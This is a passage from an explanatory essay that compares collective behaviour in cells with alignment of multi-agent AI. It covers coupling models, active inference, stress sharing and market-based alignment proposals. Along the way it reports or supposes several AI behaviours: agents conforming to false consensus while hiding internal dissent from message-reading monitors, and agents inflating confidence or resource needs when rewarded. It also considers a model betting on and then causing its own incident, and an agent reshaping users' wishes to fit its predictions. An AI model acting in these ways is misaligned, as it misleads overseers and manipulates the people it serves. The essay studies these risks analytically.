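The first part, V − V³, is how fast the cell's voltage would change without coupling. At V = 0.5 it equals 0.375, so the voltage rises, and at V = 1 it equals zero, so the voltage stays constant. The last part is the current through the gap junction, which pulls each cell's voltage towards the other's. The coupling strength, g, is higher when the junctions are more open.

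Suppose one cell starts at +1 and the other at −1. Coupling pulls them towards each other, and the two forces balance when the cells are at +x and −x, where x² = 1 − 2g.

| Coupling g | Where opposite cells balance | Does the balance survive a small nudge? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 and −1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | +0.77 and −0.77 | Yes |
| 0.3 | +0.63 and −0.63 | Yes |
| 0.4 | +0.45 and −0.45 | No |
| 0.5 or more | Nowhere except 0 and 0 | No |

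The change comes at g = 1/3. If both cells are nudged upwards by the same small amount, the gap between them and the current stay the same, so only each cell's own dynamics can push it back. They stop doing so once the voltage is closer to zero than 0.577, the point where V − V³ is largest, and the balance reaches that point when g = 1/3. With stronger coupling, a nudge grows until both cells are in the same state. *Metastability in Interacting Nonlinear Stochastic Differential Equations I* (Berglund, Fernandez and Gentz, 2006) proves this threshold as the simplest case of a result about rings of any size.

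So when g is above 1/3, the pair has two stable joint states, with both cells at +1 or both at −1. It can also repair itself. If both cells are at +1 and something knocks one to −0.5, its partner pulls it back, whereas a lone cell at −0.5 would slide to −1 and stay there. A larger knock, such as to −1.2, takes both cells to −1. Similarly, the flag tissue recovered from damage to two columns but not from the loss of a whole stripe.

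No term in this equation stores a target, measures an error or represents the pair. Stated without goal words, Levin's lesson is that sufficiently coupled units settle into a joint state and return to it after moderate disturbances. This short version is true of the model, and it also applies to AI agents if they influence one another strongly enough.

Calling the state that the cells settle on a "common target" suggests that it is worth reaching, but the goal-free version doesn't imply this. Coupling guarantees that the two cells agree. When we add their equations, the coupling terms cancel, so the sign of their starting average determines which state they agree on. Cells that start at +0.9 and −0.5 both finish at +1, and cells that start at +0.5 and −0.9 both finish at −1. If +1 happens to be the healthy state, coupling rescues the cell that started at −0.5, but it also pulls the cell that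 started at +0.5 into the unhealthy state.

Strong coupling also makes it hard for cells to leave a shared state. Berglund and colleagues add random noise to the system, which then stays near one resting state for a very long time before crossing quickly to the other. The barrier between the two states has a height of 1/4 for a lone cell and N/4 for N tightly coupled cells, because all of them must cross together. The waiting time grows exponentially with this height. If noise flips a lone cell about once in 150 units of time, ten tightly coupled cells would need roughly 5 × 10²¹ units. This stability is very useful if the tissue is in the right state.

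The same picture could explain the headless worms. Being headless could be a shallow resting state that noise eventually shakes some worms out of, while having one head is a deeper one. Pio-Lopez and colleagues ask what clock starts the late change, but this account doesn't need one. A constant chance of escaping the headless state would have produced more changes after week 10 than they saw, though by then the surviving worms had been starving for months.

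How the cells are wired also matters. For a ring where each cell touches only its two neighbours, Berglund and colleagues calculate the coupling strength above which the only balance points left are the three where all the cells are identical. It is 0.5 for two cells, about 5.2 for ten and about 507 for a hundred, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of cells. Below that strength there are also balance points where half the ring is positive and half negative. Many of these are unstable, but a ring can linger near them. If coupling falls towards zero, each cell again has its own two resting states, which resembles what Lyons and colleagues think happens in tumours.

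### Agreement without sameness

A body needs different types of cells, so the two-cell model is incomplete. In *Emergent properties of collective gene expression patterns in multicellular systems*, Smart and Zilman (2021) model cells that each have nine genes, which can be on or off. The genes within a cell influence one another so that three particular patterns, representing three cell types, are stable. The mathematics comes from the Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain could store memories as attractors. Neighbouring cells also influence one another's genes through signals. Smart and Zilman choose this second set of influences at random because nobody has measured the real ones. A single number, γ, scales the strength of the signals and corresponds to g.

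They start with a sheet of 100 cells, with one cell type on the left and another on the right, and slowly increase γ. Nothing changes until γ reaches about 0.023, when the signals from a cell's eight neighbours become strong enough to flip a gene in the right-hand type, and that half of the sheet reorganises. The left half reorganises at about 0.056. Many more rearrangements follow until the pattern stops changing at around γ = 1.

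With no signalling, each cell can rest in any of eight states (the three cell types and five by-products of the mathematics) whatever its neighbours do, which gives 8¹⁰⁰ possible stable tissues, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. With strong signalling, tissues that start in random states settle into a small number of kinds. Some are uniform, some have two cell states woven together in stripes or mazes, and some have two such regions with a border between them. The orderly tissues are the most stable and the most common. Smart and Zilman repeated this with eight different sets of random signals and got broadly the same result each time.

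Coupling can hold neighbouring cells in the same state or in different ones, and it can sustain states that no isolated cell could maintain. This is the best version of Levin's idea of a group target that doesn't rely on goals. The tissue's resting state is a property of the whole network, so we couldn't find it by studying one cell.

Smart and Zilman get this order from random signals, so order alone is easy to produce, and an orderly tissue may not work. Their sheet of cells has no function, so a maze is as good as a stripe. In real animals, natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to discard signals that produce orderly but useless tissues. In the flag simulation, the score played the same role. A designer who copies only the coupling from biology leaves out the selection that made the result good.

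### What g would be among AI agents

In cells, g depends on how easily current passes through a junction. Among AI agents, the closest equivalent is how far an agent moves its answer after reading another agent's. Dhayalkar (2026) measured this directly in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. He gave a language model a chat history in which it had put the probability of a claim at, for example, 30%, followed by a message reporting that a peer had put it at 80%. If the model then moved to 45%, it had covered 15 of the 50 points between the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.3.

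He made 73,080 such measurements on eight small, openly available models, including control runs without a peer. The weight was far from constant. Depending on the model, 5% to 24% of responses to a clearly different opinion moved away from the peer, which a gap junction in the two-cell equation can't do. The weight also changed with the wording of the message and, in another experiment, *Silent Dissent*, with whether the agent could see its earlier answer. In that experiment, scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not.

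*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) finds a threshold that resembles the one for cells. Agents see the opinions of the whole group on a choice between two options. If m is the average opinion, from −1 (everyone for the second option) to +1 (everyone for the first), the chance that an agent picks the first option is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly agents follow the majority. For a group split 55 to 45, m is 0.1. If β is 2, the next average is about 0.2, and the small majority grows. If β is 0.5, the next average is about 0.05, and it fades. The tipping point is β = 1, below which the group never settles.

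For most models β falls as the group gets larger. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces the fall to the agents' difficulty in reading weak majorities from long lists. They recognised a clear majority in a list of any length. Giving the agents a count instead of a list might therefore restore the coupling, and it is much easier for a designer than changing the model.

Agents may also agree without coupling. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult questions without seeing one another's replies, and they disagreed on only 1,048. The copies share their training, as the cells of one body share their DNA. A designer who saw them give the same answer to the other 79% might wrongly attribute their agreement to communication.

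### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Language-model agents usually converge. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), agents exchanged text messages over various networks, and their disagreement shrank exponentially, at a rate close to what classical network theory predicts. The position they reached depended mostly on the topic and the model's built-in leanings, and hardly at all on the agents' starting opinions. In the two-cell model, by contrast, the starting average determines where the cells end up.

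Dhayalkar's measurements suggest why. Coupling by itself never shifts the two cells' average, but when two of his agents exchanged views, the average usually moved. The smallest model drifted upwards by 0.23 on true claims and 0.25 on false ones, so it was becoming more agreeable without becoming better informed. Even a drift of 0.02 per round adds up to 0.6 over 30 rounds.

He then put 12 real agents together for eight rounds, and used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000. For four of the eight models, most simulated groups ended up confident in false claims, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. The real groups showed a similar pattern. By the end, agents based on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters gave false claims an average probability of 0.79, while agents based on a Llama model with 8 billion gave them 0.14. Changing the network's connections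 shifted the final average by at most 0.11, whereas changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82.

His title overstates this a little, because Yazici and colleagues find that the network does affect how fast agents agree. Together the two papers suggest that the network determines how quickly agents agree, while the model determines what they agree on. Dhayalkar's models are also tiny by the standards of 2026, and one probability is a crude measure of an agent's view of a real task. Still, his check takes few resources, and anyone who plans to run thousands of copies of a larger model could use a version of it to find out which way that model drifts.

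Testing a small group may not reveal this. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of agents had to settle on one of two words. In small groups, early chance events often decided which word won. Above a certain size, which varied with the model and the words, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. A pilot with ten agents could therefore go well even if a deployment with thousands would go badly every time.

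Debate among agents does not reliably help. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that three rounds of debate brought limited gains in accuracy and more cases in which all the agents agreed on a wrong answer. The agents' errors became more alike as the debate went on, which left the group with fewer effectively independent voters. A unanimous vote late in a debate is therefore weaker evidence for an answer than the same vote among independent agents.

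When current flows into a cell, the cell's voltage changes, but an agent influenced by other agents may change only what it says. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had given in to the majority on questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. (To name the currency of the country where Mozart was born, for example, one first has to identify the country as Austria.) In all four models tested, agents that repeated the majority's wrong answer still carried the fact behind their own original answer in their internal activity. Their consensus was partly superficial, and a monitor that reads only messages would miss the disagreement.

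*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that accuracy in debates over logic puzzles improved most when agents overturned a wrong consensus, which was fairly rare. Very strong coupling makes such reversals less likely. A group that is meant to be right as well as united needs some signal about error that doesn't come from its members' opinions. Energy rewards provided that signal for the flag tissue. For agents writing software, a set of tests could provide it, as long as no agent can delete the slow ones.

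## Cells modelled as inferring their place in a body

Coupling makes cells agree, but does not ensure that they agree on anything useful. In *Knowing one's place*, Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015) simulated cells that all carry the same description of the finished body and must each work out which part of it to become. If real cells build bodies this way, the lesson for AI would be that agents which share one model of the world, and of their roles in it, will form an aligned whole.

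### Acting so that predictions come true

The simulation applies active inference, a theory that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed to explain brains. On this theory, a system acts to make what it senses match what its model predicts. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can remove the mismatch by revising the expectation or putting on a coat.

A generative model assigns probabilities to the hidden causes of what a system senses and to the sensations each cause would produce. A cell's generative model might cover the places it could occupy in a body and the chemical signals it would detect in each.

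Free energy measures how badly a system's beliefs and sensations fit its model, so a lower value means a better fit. The name comes from physics, but this quantity concerns information and not heat. If q is the system's present belief about the causes, p is what the model assumed beforehand, and s is the sensation, then

F = D(q, p) − average of ln P(s | cause)

D measures how far the belief has moved from its starting point, and is zero if it hasn't moved. The other term is the logarithm of the probability of sensing s under each cause, averaged across the causes and weighted by how strongly the system believes in each.

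Suppose a cell is in either the head or the tail, and its model initially assigns them equal probability. In the model, the cell has a 90% chance of detecting a certain signal if it is in the head and a 20% chance if it is in the tail.

| Situation | Belief that the cell is in the head | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the signal, belief unchanged | 50% | 0.86 |
| Detects the signal, updates by Bayes' rule | 82% | 0.60 |
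| Signal disappears, belief unchanged | 82% | 2.14 |
| Signal still absent, updates by Bayes' rule | 11% | 0.80 |
| Keeps its belief and moves back to the signal | 82% | 0.60 |

For a fixed sensation, the belief given by Bayes' rule has the lowest free energy, so a system that reduces its free energy looks as if it is reasoning from evidence. When the signal disappears, the cell can reduce its free energy by changing its belief or by moving, and with these numbers moving reduces it more.

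The Markov blanket of a variable in a network is the set of other variables that, once known, make everything else irrelevant to predicting it. If a cell's interior and surroundings affect each other only through its membrane, then once the exact state of the membrane is known, examining the surroundings would reveal nothing more about the interior. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, such as the state of a cell's receptors, and active states, such as the release of a signal. In a tissue, one cell's active states are part of the surroundings that its neighbours sense.

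### Eight cells and eight places

The simulation begins with eight identical cells at the same point on a flat surface. The target is a simple body with a head, a middle and a tail, made of four types of cell. Every cell carries the same table of the eight places in this body. For each place, the table gives the position, the combination of four chemical signals that a cell there releases, and how much of each signal it should detect from the other cells. No cell starts with any information about which place is its own.

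A cell's belief is a set of eight probabilities, one for each place. The cell predicts what it should sense by averaging the rows of its table, weighted by these probabilities. It compares the prediction with its own signals, the signals of other cells (which fade with distance) and a fixed chemical gradient across the surface. In response to any mismatch, the cell shifts its belief towards the places that fit better, moves towards the concentrations it expects, and adjusts its output to suit the place it believes it has.

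Friston and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a cell can recognise its place only from the signals of cells that have already recognised theirs. Small random differences in the starting beliefs break the tie, and the signals become more informative as the cells spread out. The process can settle fully only when each cell has its own place. If two cells took the same place, another place would be empty, and the cells near it would detect less signal than their tables predict.

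Over 32 steps, each standing for several minutes, the cells dispersed quickly and took on their types at around the eighth step. Total free energy rose briefly, because the cells spread out too fast, and then fell sharply. The body had the right overall form, though the inferred places of some cells were still uncertain, either between head and middle or between middle and tail. A longer run resolved this uncertainty. In another run, Friston and colleagues cut the half-formed body in two after eight steps, duplicated the cells in each half and let both continue. Each half rebuilt the whole body, the head half a little more slowly.

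They also made malformed bodies. They left every cell's table alone and changed only how strongly the cells responded to signals.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaker response to the fixed gradient | Cells fail to migrate properly and stay unsure what they are |
| Stronger response to the gradient's vertical direction | The body comes out squashed vertically |
| Doubled response to a cell's own signals | Cells fail to migrate or specialise, and the body shrinks |
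| Weaker response to the signal that head cells release | The head is too small |
| Weaker response to the third signal | The middle cells fail to specialise |

In all of these runs, every cell had a correct plan, so checking the plans one cell at a time would have revealed no fault.

The simulation shows that a shared plan and working signals can be enough for self-assembly, as Friston and colleagues claim, but it is weak evidence about real cells. The programmers wrote the plan, copied it into every cell and supplied exactly one cell for each place. They chose four signals partly for the parallel with DNA, and they left out cell division. Each simulated cell holds a plan of the whole body, whereas Levin often stresses that no single cell knows what a finger is. Friston and colleagues suppose that genes encode this plan, but biologists have found no such list of places in a genome. In many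 textbook accounts of patterning, a cell responds to the strength of a chemical gradient, which doesn't require a plan of the whole body.

The simulation also passes the substitution test. We can describe it without the vocabulary of belief by saying that each cell moves and signals until its surroundings match a row of its table. This description is as short as the original one and also covers the cut body. The control-system reading fits the cells because they store targets. They don't learn, since their tables never change, and they don't plan ahead.

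### From a body plan to an ecosystem of AI

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to AI in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper from the research lab of the company VERSES. They expect the most capable AI to emerge from networks of people and machines that share beliefs, rather than from one ever larger model.

Friston and colleagues give the example of an elephant in a dark room. One person who feels around for a tail, some legs and a trunk will eventually work out what is there. Six people spread around the room can work it out much faster by calling out what they have found, provided they all know what a trunk is. This shared model lets each person use the others' reports as evidence. In the proposed network, agents would send one another probabilities, so every message would include a degree of confidence, and each agent would attend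 to the messages it expected to learn most from. Friston and colleagues want common standards for these messages, including a way to mark where in space each one comes from.

They treat alignment as part of a broader ability to take another agent's perspective and share parts of its model. They say shared goals come from "shared narratives", which shared generative models provide. Their roadmap ends with a stage called shared intelligence, on a timeframe of eight years. They rate the theory behind this stage as established, citing four papers, including the one with the eight-cell simulation. They rate a working demonstration as aspirational. The simulation is weak support for "established", because it has only eight cells and a programmer gave them their plan.

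Agents that share a model do not necessarily share goals. Two chess players can share an excellent model of the game and want opposite results. Active inference addresses this by including preferences in the model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains that designers normally specify an agent's target as a probability distribution over goal states or observations. Agents that share this part of the model have the same goals, but only because someone wrote the same goals into each of them or trained them to converge. Friston and colleagues describe sharing some parts of a model, and whether those parts include preferences determines whether the agents form a team or a set of well-informed opponents. They warn against relations like those of predator and prey, and also against a group losing its diversity of views.

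Newer work has developed parts of this programme. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) treats a person and an AI system as one group that reduces a collective free energy. In its naming game, one party proposes a name for something and the other accepts or rejects it according to how well it fits its own observations. This lets the two build common ground although they hold different information. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) extends each agent's model to include another's perspective, but keeps the agent's preferences as a separate component that the designer specifies, so an agent could understand another perfectly and still have no preference about what happens to it.

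*Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026) describes simulated agents that communicate with their neighbours on a social network and create new things for others to adopt. The agents formed cohesive groups that followed the network's existing clusters. This result is useful for explaining how cultures form, but it also suggests that local exchange in an AI collective can produce several internally consistent groups where the designer wanted one.

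### Magnets and rocks that infer

The free energy description applies to far more than cells and brains. The 2015 paper relies on a mathematical result about any randomly fluctuating system with a Markov blanket. Under some technical conditions, such a system always has a free energy, and its internal and active states change as if they were reducing it. In the white paper, Friston and colleagues conclude that everything that exists "can be described as engaging in inference". They extend this in a limited way to rocks, whose interiors, they say, "know" that their surroundings must be cooler than the melting point of rock, but they add that rocks aren't agents.

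*Atom as an Agent* (Hashimoto and Taniguchi, 2026) takes a similar approach to magnets. It treats each atom in a simplified magnet as an agent that predicts its own spin, which points up or down, from a variable that all the atoms share. The model is fitted to many snapshots of the spins. In the simplest magnet, the shared variable closely tracks the magnetisation, roughly the average direction of the spins, which physicists already use to summarise a magnet's state. The snapshots don't change during fitting, so the learning happens in the physicists' computer, not in the magnet. The method may be a good way to discover useful summary quantities, and it doesn't require atoms to have beliefs.

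A group can also count as a single inferring agent. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) models a school of fish as having one belief about which way the water gets darker. It cites work by Heins and co-workers, who showed mathematically that coupled spins, each treated as an active-inference agent, perform inference as a group.

If the free-energy description fits magnets as well as minds, its fit to cells is very little evidence that cells infer. Suppose someone puts the odds at three to one against cells literally inferring their place in a body. If the description would fit equally well whether or not they did, then by Bayes' rule, learning that it fits leaves those odds unchanged.

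A particular generative model, however, can be wrong. The eight-cell model predicts that weakening one signal will shrink the head and leave the rest largely unchanged. Friston and colleagues suggest fitting such models to measurements of real tissue and comparing rival versions, as neuroscientists do with brain recordings. A good fit would support the model's predictions. To support the claim that cells literally infer their place, experimenters would also have to edit a cell's supposed belief directly, as they would a tissue's stored target, and see the cell move toward the corresponding place.

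### Boundaries in the diagram and boundaries in the world

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a change in the meaning of "Markov blanket" has made the case for literal inference look stronger than it is. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of a diagram that a researcher draws to show which variables depend on which. In writing on active inference, the term often means a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues name the statistical version after the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physical version after Friston, and argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that Friston blankets exist.

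Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. A variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. Both a command from the brain and a tap from a doctor's hammer can make spinal neurons fire, so the tap belongs to the blanket of the brain's command. Yet nobody thinks the hammer is part of the patient's boundary, and Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the spinal neurons should infer the doctor's intentions. They also point out that researchers must decide which variables to include and which to call internal. In an earlier simulation by Friston, cell-like boundaries seemed to form in a soup of particles, but the method for finding them counted only electrochemical influences and ignored the simulation's mechanical forces.

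Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson reply in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*. They define the fallacy as concluding that, because a model's parts don't literally match the world, the model is merely a useful instrument. Frictionless planes don't exist, but they help physicists describe real slopes, and a Markov blanket could similarly represent a real boundary without being one. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022) make the same argument against Bruineberg and colleagues in *Scientific Realism about Friston blankets without Literalism*. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) prefer a continuum between the two readings to a sharp division.

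Kirchhoff and colleagues are right that an inexact model can still describe something real. This defeats one argument against the claim that cells make inferences, but it doesn't show that they do. Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude only that realism is "a live and tenable option".

Friston's own position is also weaker than a claim of literal inference. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, he says "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. He adds that describing neurons as inferring is exact at a suitable scale, just as astronomers can describe the moon's path exactly while treating it as a sphere. Kirchhoff replies in *Response to Karl Friston* that such exactness holds only under idealised conditions, like Galileo's rule that a ball rolling into a frictionless hollow climbs to its starting height on the other side. A commenter under that post makes what seems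 to be the better objection, that ignoring friction takes a physical property away from the ball, whereas calling neural activity "inference" adds meaning, a property the physics never contained.

### Building the inference in

None of this undermines the AI proposal, because an engineer can write a generative model into a program and have it compute probabilities. Whether the program works doesn't depend on whether cells do the same. Friston and colleagues say they want to separate the principles of intelligence from the details of particular organisms, although they close by citing the human body as a reason for optimism.

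Leaving aside the claims about cells, the lesson is that agents can divide up work without a manager if they share a list of roles and can reliably see which roles others have taken. For example, eight software agents might share a document that describes eight parts of a project and a log of who is doing what. Each agent reads the log and takes a part that nobody has. If log entries arrive late, two agents can take the same part and leave another undone, even though each has read the document correctly. This example and the malformed bodies both suggest testing the channel between agents as well as the agents.

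Most current agents are language models, which have no table of beliefs that an engineer can read. A shared document is only a rough substitute, since two agents may interpret it differently. Friston and colleagues argue that explicit models would be easier to audit. This is a good reason to want them, but it is an engineering argument that doesn't depend on evidence from embryos.

A shared plan also leaves open whom the group serves, since the simulated cells would have assembled a useless body just as faithfully.

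Minimising free energy also creates a problem for AI that works for people. Like the cell that lost its signal, an agent with a mistaken belief about what its users want can either correct the belief or act on the users until they behave as it predicted. In the 2015 paper, Friston and colleagues write that a system can "become the author of its environment", and that the causes in its model need not exist if its actions can produce their effects. This ability helps eight cells make a body where there was none. An agent that serves people needs a further rule that it revises its predictions about their wishes when those predictions fail, rather than trying to change the wishes.

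## Shared stress signals and the proposal to align AI through markets

In the eight-cell simulation, every cell carried the plan of the whole body. In an April 2026 preprint, Lyons and colleagues propose a way to align agents without such a plan. They suggest that each agent should experience the trouble it causes others as its own. They think stress signals make this happen in cells, and that a market could do the same for people and AI.

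### From noisy neighbours to cognitive light cones

The argument starts from the economic idea of an externality, which is an effect on someone who did not agree to it, such as the noise from a neighbour's party. On this view, misaligned AI is bad because it affects people in ways they did not choose, so aligning AI with people means removing the externalities between them.

Lyons and colleagues then argue that economists have no proper definition of an externality. Suppose Alice gets $10 worth of enjoyment from a loud party and Bob loses $20 worth of sleep. If both are rational, Bob might pay her $15 to stop, leaving each of them $5 better off. If the party is worth $20 to Alice and the sleep is worth $10 to Bob, he keeps his money and puts up with the noise. Either way Bob has chosen the outcome, since he could also have bought earplugs or moved. By the same reasoning, a perfectly rational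 Bob also chooses the orbit of Mars. The definition therefore needs a limit on what counts as Bob's choice, and Lyons and colleagues propose his cognitive light cone. They define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cone, as a carbon monoxide leak does for a person with no detector.

Many economists would object to the bargain between Alice and Bob. Ronald Coase, whose 1960 article made this kind of reasoning famous, stressed that real bargaining is costly, and neighbours often can't agree on a price or trust each other to keep to it. Lyons and colleagues answer that the cost of bargaining is a cost like any other, so it can't define an externality.

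Their own definition has a different problem. They say a storm is not an externality for someone insured against it. By that standard, an AI agent that wipes the files of a company insured against data loss imposes no externality on the company, yet most people would call the agent misaligned.

The comparison with cells adds little to this part of the argument. Lyons and colleagues treat externality as a generalised form of cancer. Without its goal words, their definition describes a disturbance that a regulator cannot correct, which also fits a thermostat with a broken heater, where nobody has been wronged. The definition matters morally only because people should have a say in what happens to them, and that claim doesn't depend on tumours.

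### Stress that leaks

In this theory, stress is the distance between a system's present state and its target. Self-interested parts of a group have no reason to accommodate one another and don't know about one another's problems. Stress sharing is supposed to solve both difficulties. A cell in the wrong place releases a signal that raises its neighbours' stress, and they change their behaviour until their stress falls.

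Levin suggests in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) that a cell responds to its neighbour's stress because all the cells in a body use the same stress molecules. A stress molecule from a neighbour carries no mark of its origin, just like calcium that crosses a gap junction. Lyons and colleagues call this property memory anonymization. Selfish cells could then help one another, because each would only be lowering its own stress.

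Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, used a simulation to test how useful stress sharing would be. They scrambled a black-and-white picture of a smiling face on a grid and had the cells restore it. A cell is stressed if its colour is wrong for its position, and stress is either on or off. Cells already in the right place send out a signal that attracts stressed cells of the colour needed nearby. A stressed cell moves towards the strongest signal by swapping places with the cells in its path. It gets stuck when it meets a correct cell, unless stress sharing is switched on, in which case the correct cell opens a temporary tunnel to let it through.

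Shreesha and Levin evolved three populations for 1,000 generations and averaged ten runs. Cells in one population shared stress, cells in another could move but not share stress, and cells in the third could not move, so only mutation improved the picture. In each generation, the 10% of grids with the best finished pictures produced the next generation. A perfect picture has a fitness of 1.

| Grid | Cells share stress | Cells move but don't share | Cells can't move |
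|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | Perfect by about generation 100 | Never perfect | Perfect or nearly so at generation 1,000 |
| 30 × 30 | Perfect by about generation 400 | 0.91 at generation 1,000 | 0.975 at generation 1,000 |
| 50 × 50 | Not perfect, and no better than cells that can't move | Early gains, then a plateau | Not perfect |

On the middle grid, the best embryos that shared stress made about 4,500 swaps while they developed, compared with about 100 without sharing. Shreesha and Levin report that the benefit held across grid sizes, but on the largest grid, sharing had not overtaken simple mutation when the runs ended, and they lacked the computing power to continue.

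The simulation shows that it helps a great deal if cells that have finished let others through, but it doesn't test whether untraceable signals produce that help. A cell with its own stress looks for another position, whereas a correct cell that receives stress stays where it is and opens a tunnel. The program therefore distinguishes a cell's own stress from a neighbour's, and the programmers wrote the helpful response into it. The helper also loses nothing by opening a tunnel. The striped tissue of Pio-Lopez and colleagues was closer to the theory, because a cell that sent stress raised its own level and its neighbours' levels equally, and evolution determined whether and how the cells used the signal.

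Shreesha and Levin compared maps of the stress with the picture that the cells were building. The similarity rose from about 0.53 to just over 0.6 as the cells built a thumbs-up sign, but fell from about 0.48 to 0.25 as they built a smiling face. For random maps, it stayed near 0.5. Shreesha and Levin conclude that someone who didn't already know the target couldn't work it out from the stress. Similarly, someone reading a log of complaints from a group of AI agents might learn how far the group is from its target without learning what the target is.

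The stress-sharing hypothesis can be stated without describing cells as having goals. Under this hypothesis, a cell leaks more of a molecule when it is out of place, and the molecule makes nearby cells easier to displace. This wording is as short as the original.

### Prices and the alignment compiler

Lyons and colleagues see the same process in a market for bread. When someone finds that a loaf has gone mouldy and buys another, the purchase pushes the price up slightly. Other shoppers then buy a little less, adjusting to that person's problem without knowing the person exists.

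But the other shoppers buy less because bread costs more, not because they mistake a stranger's hunger for their own. The person with the mouldy loaf also had to pay to affect the price, while a cell in the simulation sends its stress signal for free. Payment makes shoppers respond to someone else's need, which cells are supposed to do because they can't tell another cell's stress from their own. A hungry person with no money doesn't raise the price of bread, so other shoppers don't respond to their hunger.

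The proposal for AI builds on another of Levin's ideas, the anatomical compiler. This hoped-for technology would translate a desired body shape into the signals that get cells to build it. Lyons and colleagues find an economic counterpart in a proposal for central banks. Suppose a bank wants the total money value of the country's output to grow by 5% a year. It could create a contract whose value depends on actual growth. If traders expect 7%, they buy, and each purchase automatically makes the bank take a step that slows growth. They stop buying when they expect 5%. The bank reaches its target by using the traders' knowledge, without a detailed model of the economy.

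An alignment compiler would do the same with AI. People would use markets to learn from AI systems what it would take for them to align their behaviour with ours, and trades could trigger the necessary changes automatically. Lyons and colleagues expect honest answers because markets reward traders for acting on what they believe. People might be the ones who have to change. Following Coase, Lyons and colleagues hold that misalignment is reciprocal, since stopping Alice's party for Bob's sake harms Alice, and that it makes sense to fix it wherever that is cheapest.

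The comparison with the central bank fails in two ways. Nobody publishes a figure for how well aligned an AI system is, as statisticians do for the size of the economy, so it is unclear what the contracts would pay out on. An AI system can also change its own behaviour far more easily than an ordinary trader can change national output. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a certain model causes a serious incident this month, and it trades at $5. If the model buys 1,000 contracts for $5,000 and then causes an incident, it makes $95,000. The market's operator could ban the model from trading on itself, but the reason for including the model was its knowledge of itself. Contracts on a catastrophe have a further defect, because the holders might not survive to collect.

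### Ten units of compute

A smaller case shows how a lesson from cells can fail when applied to AI agents. Two agents share ten units of computing power, divided in proportion to the need each reports. The first needs 2 units and the second needs 8. If both report honestly, they get 2 and 8. If the first reports 8, each gets 5, which is three more than the first needs and three fewer than the second needs. The second can restore the original division by reporting 32, and the first can then raise its own figure again. After a few rounds, the reports carry no information about need.

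An agent that only wants to finish its own task has no use for spare units, so it gains nothing by exaggerating here. But it has a reason to exaggerate whenever there aren't enough units for both agents. If the true needs are 6 and 8, honest reports give the first agent about 4.3 units. By reporting 12, it gets the 6 it needs and leaves the other with 4.

A cell that responds to stress signals leaked by a neighbour can't question whether the neighbour really needs help. An AI agent can, since it usually sees who sent a message and has its own record of what it needs. If a designer removed the senders' names from the reports, each agent would still know which report was its own, but nobody could find out which agents had exaggerated their needs.

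### When honesty pays

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people produce a good outcome. Its strongest guarantee is that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 can't gain by bidding $120. The higher bid changes the result only if the highest competing bid is between $100 and $120, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the painting is worth to them.

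The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule extends this by charging each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose the first agent needs 2 units and values each at $5, and the second needs 8 and values each at $3. If both report honestly, each gets what it needs and neither pays, because neither has displaced the other. If the first agent claims to want 8 units at $5 each, it gets them, and the second is left with 2. The second has lost six units worth $18, so the first pays $18 for six units it has no use for.

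This guarantee has limits, as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that when a group chooses among three or more options and its members may rank them in any order, any rule that always makes honesty the best choice is in effect a dictatorship. Payments can get around the theorem, but only for participants who value money consistently. An alignment compiler would try to find which of many arrangements AI systems would accept. The theorem covers this kind of question, so the compiler would need payments that the systems value.

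It is unclear whether a language model has steady values of this kind. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem that VCG fails for agents whose preferences depend on their prompts, because some assignment of prompts makes lying better than honesty. The standard proof that honesty is the best strategy under VCG still holds for any fixed set of preferences, so the theorem is better read as a warning that a model may have no single true valuation to report.

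### Agents with a reason to exaggerate

Language-model agents misreport when they are rewarded for it. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models how confident they were in their contributions, then asked again under rules that rewarded the agents reporting the highest confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reported confidence was 0.218 higher than after a neutral second request. Among eligible agents, 95.8% crossed the selection cutoff.

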